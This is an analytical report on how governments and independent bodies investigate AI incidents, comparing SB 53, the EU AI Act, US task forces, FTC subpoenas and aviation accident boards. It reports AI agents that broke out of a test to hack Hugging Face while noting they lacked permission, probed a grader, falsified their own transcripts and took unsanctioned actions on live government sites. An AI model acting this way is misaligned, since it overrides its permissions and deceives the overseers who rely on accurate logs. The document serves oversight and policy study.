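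The state would have learned very little from a report anyway. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand transcripts or question staff. The public would probably have learned even less, because these reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

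SB 53's rules on false statements and redactions are more useful when accounts conflict. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make them about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. If they redact a document that the law requires them to publish, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires developers to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

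The EU's rules fit the attack better. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these mainly by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025 as a way of complying with the Act, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and requires updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

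GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU, but this does not show whether the company believed it had a duty to. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies have placed on the European market. The Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. It can now demand documents and have independent experts evaluate a model, but it does not have to do either after an incident.

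New York's law was not yet in force. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition of a reportable incident close to California's, so a similar attack next year would probably raise the same dispute there, with much less time to resolve it.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting has to cover more than the most advanced models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. Requiring developers to report incidents does little here, because a developer cannot see what its model does on a stranger's computer. Smaller models from the large companies can also escape the rules. Anthropic's witness told the California hearing that one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier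 model, and asked whether the threshold was too high.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Several governments already had reporting rules when these incidents happened. The public nevertheless heard about them from independent researchers, the AI companies, the organisations that agents had breached, and government testers. GovAI concluded in its September brief that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. It recommended that policymakers:

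1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution of agents;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbor arrangements that encourage candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

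The first two changes could have mattered before the attack. Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If California's 15-day limit had applied to such an event, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have received a report by about 10 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the office would have known what to do with the report.

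Better attribution would help website owners such as the Education Department. With rules on preserving data, METR might have obtained the messages that agents exchanged before 7 July.

Near-miss reporting could also produce more reports than a small office can read. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, and agents presumably try many more things that fail. Lawmakers would have the difficult task of setting a severity threshold that covers the event of 26 May but not every blocked request, because GovAI's phrase "sufficiently serious" does not define one. A safe harbor has a different weakness, since one regulator's promise of leniency offers little protection if others can still use the same report in a lawsuit.

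OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had previously lobbied against SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### The Super Intelligence Force

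In the United States, the White House has told companies to report incidents but has not yet created a legal duty to do so. On 4 October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first test came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website instead of a practice copy (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

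The task force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents, repair the harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force as saying, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." It called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

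A week later, Clayton still said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The earlier statement was therefore a strong political demand but probably not a binding rule. Companies still have reasons to comply, since the administration buys their products and can investigate them in other ways.

At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, 16 October, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to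 the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also define near misses.

The Hugging Face attack would easily count as a control incident, because the agents broke out of their test and wrote in their reasoning that they lacked permission to attack. The definition does not require deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But actions an attacker tricks an agent into taking count as instructed, so a case like EchoLeak would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This distinction is sensible for assigning causes, but someone has to work out why an agent acted before classifying the incident, which can take weeks, as Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its own incidents showed.

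By 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Its charter requires it to look for improvements under existing legal authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The result could also affect California, because SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

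### Inquiries with legal powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has probably gone furthest in demanding records. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October, as a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers past safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to other organisations later.

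The FTC could use these powers to obtain records that METR never saw, including internal messages about who decided to restart OpenAI's cyber tests in July. But if a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can withhold legally privileged documents. The FTC must generally keep what it collects confidential, so the public might not see the evidence unless the agency sues. It has not published any findings about the incidents.

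The FTC is also asking a narrower question than METR did. It has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it wants to know whether the companies misled consumers or failed to take reasonable precautions. It may establish what executives knew without determining why the agents sought information about a grader. A settlement might leave the disputed facts unresolved.

State attorneys general are also investigating. California's Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He is examining whether the company met its legal duty to prevent its models from carrying out cyberattacks. An incident that falls below SB 53's reporting threshold may still violate other laws,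 so the state can investigate an event that nobody had to report. Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states also seeking information from OpenAI, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. None of these offices has yet published an account of the attack.

In September, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, but a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses and seek to have those who refuse held in contempt. Knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime even for a voluntary witness. Mission Local reported that month that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". What the public knows about the attack still comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

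The Australian inquiry into the Medicare breach has established more, because its documents show when the breach happened and when each step in the delay that followed took place. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against someone in California. They therefore depend on a foreign company wanting to keep good relations with Australia.

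The inquiry has been much less able to establish what the agent saw. OpenAI's assurance that it found no evidence of access to personal information rests on the company's own review. Services Australia could compare this with its server logs if they recorded the requests in enough detail and nobody deleted them in the 83 days before OpenAI's email arrived. A hearing is a poor place for such work. California's hearing in August had the same problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic shared a 50-minute slot, according to the California State Assembly's agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

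### What Cruise showed its regulators

A company can also give officials a false impression while believing, or claiming, that it has shown them everything. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

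The day after the crash, Cruise showed video of it to officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV said the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the complete video.

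The law firm Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise to investigate, published its report in January 2024. It found that Cruise had meant to play the full video in several meetings without explaining it, but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the criticisms are more persuasive than the finding about intent.

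California's Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. In September 2024 the federal road safety agency obtained a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that had left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The earlier permit suspension did Cruise far more damage than these penalties, since the company stopped driverless operations nationwide and its chief executive resigned.

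The written reports omitted the dragging, and anyone could compare them with the video, so the federal agencies did not have to settle what had appeared on a screen on 3 October. Officials dealing with an AI developer could avoid the same argument by asking for the files, keeping a copy, and requiring a written description that mentions the worst known fact. The email in the Australian documents can be compared in the same way with OpenAI's later descriptions of the Medicare breach.

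### Britain's AI Security Institute as its own investigator

AISI has much more technical skill than most government bodies. When agents misbehaved in its own test, it had all the transcripts and could repeat the runs, so it did not have to wait for a developer to choose the evidence.

AISI had reasons to emphasise the models' conduct and say less about its own decisions, such as giving the agents internet access, but it disclosed those decisions. Anthropic, which published a separate assessment of the same test, had the opposite incentive because blaming the test would have made its model look better. It still confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions, so the basic facts are fairly secure.

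Neither AISI nor Anthropic is well placed to judge whether AISI should have run the test that way. AISI would be judging its own conduct, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in good relations with a government tester to which it gives models voluntarily. An outsider would need any risk assessment AISI wrote beforehand and the messages in which its staff decided how much access to allow. OpenAI's agreement kept the same kinds of records from METR.

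### Are governments neutral?

Governments have their own interests in how an incident looks, even though they have no shares to protect. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force exists partly to keep the United States ahead in AI and that its charter warns against overregulation. Clayton compared its approach to aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The precedent is awkward because Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the safety regulator's mandate in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to argue that the two goals conflicted.

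Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has a similar conflict, since he also helps lead the task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the task force seems more interested in industry leadership than regulation. In September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cyber tests end up hacking someone. His task force role gives him a reason to go easy on the companies, but his remarks suggest that he had partly made up his mind against them before the subpoenas went out.

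Hugging Face, the affected company, also has connections to the administration. Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump on AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). There is no sign that these connections have influenced any inquiry, but an official account of the attack would have to address them openly.

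California's officials were judging a law that their governor had signed after vetoing a stricter one. Snow works in the governor's Office of Emergency Services, and a finding that SB 53 had failed would have embarrassed Newsom. The critics had interests too. Wiener is running for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the attack helped him argue that he had been right about SB 1047.

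Governments can also be victims, and may prefer to stay anonymous. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site, Anthropic said it had not named some of the agencies whose websites its models misused because those affected had asked it not to. The White House, though, wanted the company to be fully transparent with the public. An agency may not want to reveal a weakness, which is a fair reason to delay naming it, but it may also want to avoid questions about why it never noticed the intrusion.

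Lack of technical capacity may be a bigger problem than bias. After the visa applications, the task force told the public that the activity had stopped, and cited Anthropic as its source. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in technology. The federal government employs specialists at NIST, but NIST mostly writes standards and cannot compel AI companies to hand over records. The FTC has that power but specialises in consumer protection. An FTC lawyer who obtained 1,300 transcripts would have the same trouble reading them as METR did, and would need either outside experts or an AI model, perhaps one made by a company under investigation.

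## Permanent accident boards as a model

The officials who can demand records of the Hugging Face attack mostly lack the expertise to interpret them, while METR has the expertise but can't demand the records. In American aviation, one permanent body has both the authority and the expertise. This is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity used the NTSB as the model for a board to review cyber incidents, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. Members of Congress from both parties have since proposed boards that would also cover AI.

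### How the NTSB reaches a finding

After a major crash, the NTSB sends a team to the site under an investigator-in-charge. The team takes custody of the wreckage and the flight recorders and decides who may examine them. The NTSB can also inspect company records and issue subpoenas, which federal courts enforce. Its investigation normally has priority over those of other agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the crash may have been an intentional crime.

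The NTSB has only about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every part of every aircraft, so it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to become "parties" to the investigation. These usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part automatically. Each party supplies technical staff but may not send lawyers or insurers. The staff join groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls, each led by an NTSB investigator. A Boeing engineer can explain how a part works, but the airline's engineer and the union's pilot see the same evidence and have good reason to object if the explanation unfairly favours Boeing.

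The groups write factual reports, which the parties check for accuracy. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties. A manufacturer may submit its own proposed findings, but it does not draft or edit the board's.

The NTSB puts the factual reports, interview transcripts, test results and party submissions in a public docket, usually before the board votes, so readers can compare the board's reasoning with most of its evidence. Some material stays private. For example, the board is not allowed to release cockpit sound recordings and publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts.

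Finally, the five board members meet in public, question the staff, and vote on the findings, the recommendations and the "probable cause". A majority decides, and members who disagree can publish their reasons. A party that has new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong can later petition the board to reconsider.

A March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, shows how this procedure deals with conflicting accounts of an automated system. A Tesla steered by the company's Autopilot software hit a highway barrier, killing the driver. Tesla published details from the car's logs and suggested the driver was to blame. The NTSB removed the company from the investigation for releasing information without permission, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver had failed to respond, probably because a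 game on his phone had distracted him. It also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. Tesla's account had been partly right but had left out the company's own role in the crash.

A single official account also makes mistakes easier to correct. On 2 December 2026, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked the company. OpenAI and METR had identified only OpenAI's models. An NTSB-style finding would have given editors an obvious place to check the claim, though it would not have prevented the error.

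Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. This protects the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause. Litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about facts but not give opinions on the cause. A company has only slightly less to fear from explaining a flaw to the NTSB, because plaintiffs often need the facts most. Researchers at RAND, whom the NTSB had asked to review its work, warned around 2000 that the prospect of lawsuits gave the parties to an investigation a strong reason to steer it. They recommended that the board rely more on outside experts with no stake in the result.

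### Why the board is separate from the regulator

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. For example, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and let Boeing do much of the checking itself, before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. If the FAA had been the only American investigator, it would have been judging its own work.

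Separation may also encourage witnesses to talk, because the NTSB cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. The drawback is that the board cannot order anyone to fix anything. It makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days but can refuse.

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA, but Britain's AI Security Institute and the Super Intelligence Force already have similar conflicts of interest.

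### When official investigators disagree

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt was entitled to lead the investigation because the plane crashed in international waters, but it asked the NTSB to lead instead. American and Egyptian investigators worked from the same recordings. The captain left the cockpit, leaving the relief first officer alone at the controls. The autopilot disconnected and the plane began to dive while the first officer repeated "I rely on God" in Arabic. The captain returned and urged him to pull up. The two halves of the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions, which can happen when one pilot pulls on the controls and the other pushes.

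In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected the claim that he had dived deliberately. It argued that a mechanical fault in the elevator controls was more plausible, and pointed to damaged rivets in the recovered parts. The NTSB had tested possible failures and found none that both matched the recorded movements and would have prevented the pilots from recovering.

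The NTSB had the better argument, because the Egyptian explanation required a fault that nobody had shown could produce the recorded dive. But each country's conclusion also favoured its own industry, as Egypt owned the airline and Boeing is American. More data would probably not have made them agree, since they disagreed about how to interpret recordings they both accepted. The NTSB was wise to leave the pilot's motive open. Anthropic would have avoided its retraction in September 2026 if it had been as careful about what Claude believed.

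The disagreement over Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 was narrower. On 10 March 2019, the Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False readings from a sensor caused automated flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Ethiopia led the investigation because the crash happened there. The United States took part because the aircraft was designed and built there, and France's accident agency, the BEA, extracted the data from the recorders.

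Under international aviation rules, a country leading an investigation sends its draft report to the other countries involved and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It must then change the report to reflect their comments or, if the commenting countries wish, attach the comments to it. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 without attaching the NTSB's latest comments, and the NTSB published them itself a few days later. The BEA released its own comments in January 2023.

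Ethiopia's investigators, the NTSB and the BEA all accepted that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Ethiopia blamed the sensor's false readings on an electrical fault that it linked to production defects, whereas the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB and the BEA also argued that Ethiopia had paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. The BEA's agreement is valuable because the NTSB's criticism shifted some blame from an American manufacturer to an Ethiopian crew. France had less at stake, although a half-French company made the engines. Readers can treat the role of MCAS as settled and the cause of the sensor failure as disputed, which they could not do if each country had published only a verdict.

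No treaty says who leads the investigation when an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign computer. If the aviation rules applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would lead, American officials would take part, and both would see a draft of the report.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft's missing key

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under Biden's order, was the closest American precedent for an AI accident board. Its most important report covered a break-in at Microsoft in May and June 2023, when hackers linked to China read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft used to validate logins, which let them forge access to other people's accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own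 logs and alerted Microsoft.

In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how it had probably lost the key. The company wrote that a system had crashed in 2021 and the key had ended up in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails. It said staff had then moved the file to a less secure network, where the hackers could have found it. But Microsoft had no crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November that its published account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to do so.

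The board's report, published three weeks later, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, but neither the company nor the board could say how the hackers had obtained the key. The board's admission of this was a considerable improvement on the earlier explanation, which was detailed but unsupported.

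The board did this without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps partly because the American government is a major customer, but a company with less to lose could have refused. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that subpoenas would be useful where companies had profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). Another witness opposed giving the board this power. A common concern is that companies will share less voluntarily once they expect subpoenas. The Microsoft case is some evidence that persuasion can work, but it does not show what the board would have learned with the power to demand documents.

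Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board were part-time, and many had other jobs in government or the security industry. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review because Google is a competitor. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which Congress did not pass, would have given the board a firmer legal basis. It would also have reserved seats for bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and required outside members to serve in a personal capacity.

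This made the board easy to abolish in practice. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members along with those of other DHS advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished the review. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to reinstate the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

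### Two bills for an AI board

On 24 September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which borrows a lot from the NTSB. The president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal fault, according to Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

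Which incidents the board would investigate is less clear. Johnson says it would cover hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov says it would also cover other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident fits the second description more easily than the first. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was not a hack, so it would probably fall outside both. The planned technical staff include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, who could trace a break-in well but might not know how training had led a model to attempt one.

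Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced a rival bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. The board would need a majority vote to open a review and would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would also publish its criteria for choosing incidents. Neither article mentions subpoenas.

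| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Law | Executive order | Law, if passed | Law, if passed |
| Home | Independent | DHS | Independent; coordinates with the commerce secretary | CISA, within DHS |
| Subpoenas | Yes | No | Yes | Press summaries mention none |
| Legal fault | Does not assign it | Did not assign it | Would not assign it | Would not assign it |

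Placing a board inside CISA would repeat the arrangement that Congress ended for the NTSB in 1975. CISA helps protect federal networks, so the board might have to examine its own parent agency after an AI agent broke into one. But a small board could start sooner if it borrowed CISA's staff and security clearances.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and there was no public sign that the Senate had acted on Markey's. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Markey's bill should then have a better chance. Democrats will hold the Senate 56 to 44 and control the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome delaying tactics, and President Trump could veto one that passed. The ROOT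 CAUSE Act's bipartisan sponsorship may therefore matter more than its weaker design.

A law would protect a new board better than an executive order protected the old one, but not completely. The NTSB is established by law, yet in May 2025 Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR's July proposal, listed in its *Updates* as "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents", is for investigating why a model tends to misbehave, whereas Markey's board would begin with a security breach. The Decoder describes an investigation in two parts. The first covers the conditions in which the behaviour occurred, the safeguards in place, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.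 The second covers how the behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

Investigators would rerun the model in similar situations, interview staff, and use another AI model to search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. In the most thorough investigations, they would run ablations, retraining the model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. If agents trained without rewards for cheating no longer attacked outside systems, that would be much stronger evidence about the cause than anything in their chains of thought.

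METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish basic facts. The proposal needs companies' consent, whereas a board with subpoena power could demand the access METR lists and hire researchers like METR's to use it.

### Does the aviation model fit AI?

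Aviation investigators can rely on wreckage, which is hard to fake, and flight recorders, which the crew cannot edit. Agents at OpenAI, by contrast, falsified parts of their own transcripts. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. A law could require developers to keep the equivalent of a flight recorder, a log stored where the agents cannot reach it, and to regularly deposit digital fingerprints of the log, called hashes, with an outside body. Changing even one character of the log would change its hash, so the deposited hashes would reveal any later tampering, but not a false entry that an agent had made before the hash was taken.

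Investigators of AI incidents also have a large advantage over the NTSB, because they can share identical copies of a transcript and restart a preserved model from the moment before it misbehaved. But a board would need the power to order the developer to preserve the model and provide a safe place to run it. Even a board with strong powers cannot recover records that nobody made or kept. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, Boeing could not find paperwork for the factory work that had left the panel without its bolts, and the security video had been overwritten.

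Secrecy is a more difficult problem. Aircraft makers show their designs to a regulator before selling them, but AI developers do not have to show a regulator their training methods, which competitors want to see. The law limits when the NTSB can release the trade secrets it handles. An AI board could likewise inspect everything but publish less, though readers would then have to trust it on the points they could not check. The board would also become a target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

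A board could learn much about an incident without seeing the training secrets. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House hearing on 2 December that incidents like the Hugging Face attack "trace back to human decisions", as Johnson reported. People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Emails and interviews could show why OpenAI gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but they could not explain why the agents did so. Even with full access to its own training records, Anthropic found no single source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so a board might have to report that part of the cause is unknown.

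The party system partly answers the objection that most experts work for the developers, since the NTSB also depends on manufacturers' engineers. But in aviation the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union often want to blame each other, and each knows enough to challenge the others. After an AI incident, the developer may be the only party that understands the model. Hugging Face could correct OpenAI about Hugging Face's servers but not about reinforcement learning. A board would need its own specialists, and could add researchers from METR, universities or government institutes to each investigative group. Staff from rival developers would also have the knowledge, but they would have the strongest reasons to look for secrets or exaggerate a competitor's failings.

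There may also be too many incidents to investigate each one. The Decoder reports that METR's May study documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. If three investigators spent two months on each case, the work would take 264 person-months. METR's 25 technical staff, working on nothing else, would need almost 11 months.

The NTSB handles well over a thousand aviation accidents a year by giving most of them little attention. Most are crashes of small aircraft and get only a short report, and the board members vote publicly on only a few. An AI board could likewise keep full investigations for the worst incidents and those that reveal a new kind of failure. It would also have to publish early results, because a developer may replace a model long before an investigation ends. Ethiopia took almost four years to finish its report on Flight 302, but published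 the basic evidence about the repeated nose-down commands within a month of the crash.

Aviation has a separate system for near misses. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Markey's reporting system would work similarly, but anonymity would be harder to preserve. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a report describing an unusual test might identify the developer even without its name.

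## When to accept a body's account

The United States has no AI accident board yet, so anyone who wants to know what happened in an incident has to choose which of the existing bodies to believe. Few people can check the evidence themselves, so most have to rely on deference, which means accepting a claim because a source they judge reliable asserts it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato, who asked whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

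### Why deference can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people would have worse beliefs if they believed only what they could verify. A layperson may be unable to gather the evidence for a claim, judge its quality or even understand it, but can still have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. If beliefs held on this basis were irrational, then most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational. People's beliefs would also become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig considered absurd.

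Experts also defer to each other. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams had looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had calculated a given number in it. The outside researchers at OpenAI were in a similar position when they had AI agents do most of their reading.

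Hardwig added that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. A reader may believe a newspaper because it cites a company, and believe the company because its staff have read the transcripts. If the staff misread the transcripts, the newspaper's good reputation does not make its report correct.

He also listed cases in which a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, lie, refuse to admit a mistake or cover for colleagues. These suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. The public therefore has more reason to care about METR's ties to AI companies than a rival researcher who has the same transcripts.

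Hardwig's argument helps much less when experts disagree, as they do in most disputed incidents. He conceded that a layperson who has no way to rank the experts has no method for deciding between them, and must either suspend judgment or choose on a non-rational basis.

### Evidence about the experts

Goldman was more optimistic. He identified five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests, and their track records.

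Arguments are useful even to people who cannot fully judge them. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. In the dispute over why agents attacked Hugging Face, a reader without training in machine learning can see that a search for solutions does not explain why agents with the correct flags carried on. Goldman warned against judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they respond, since a well-coached witness can sound more knowledgeable than an honest specialist.

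Outsiders can often find information about interests more easily. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows only the sponsor therefore has good reason to treat a favourable result from a company as weaker evidence. The gap does not prove that the money changed the conclusions, because companies may sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising.

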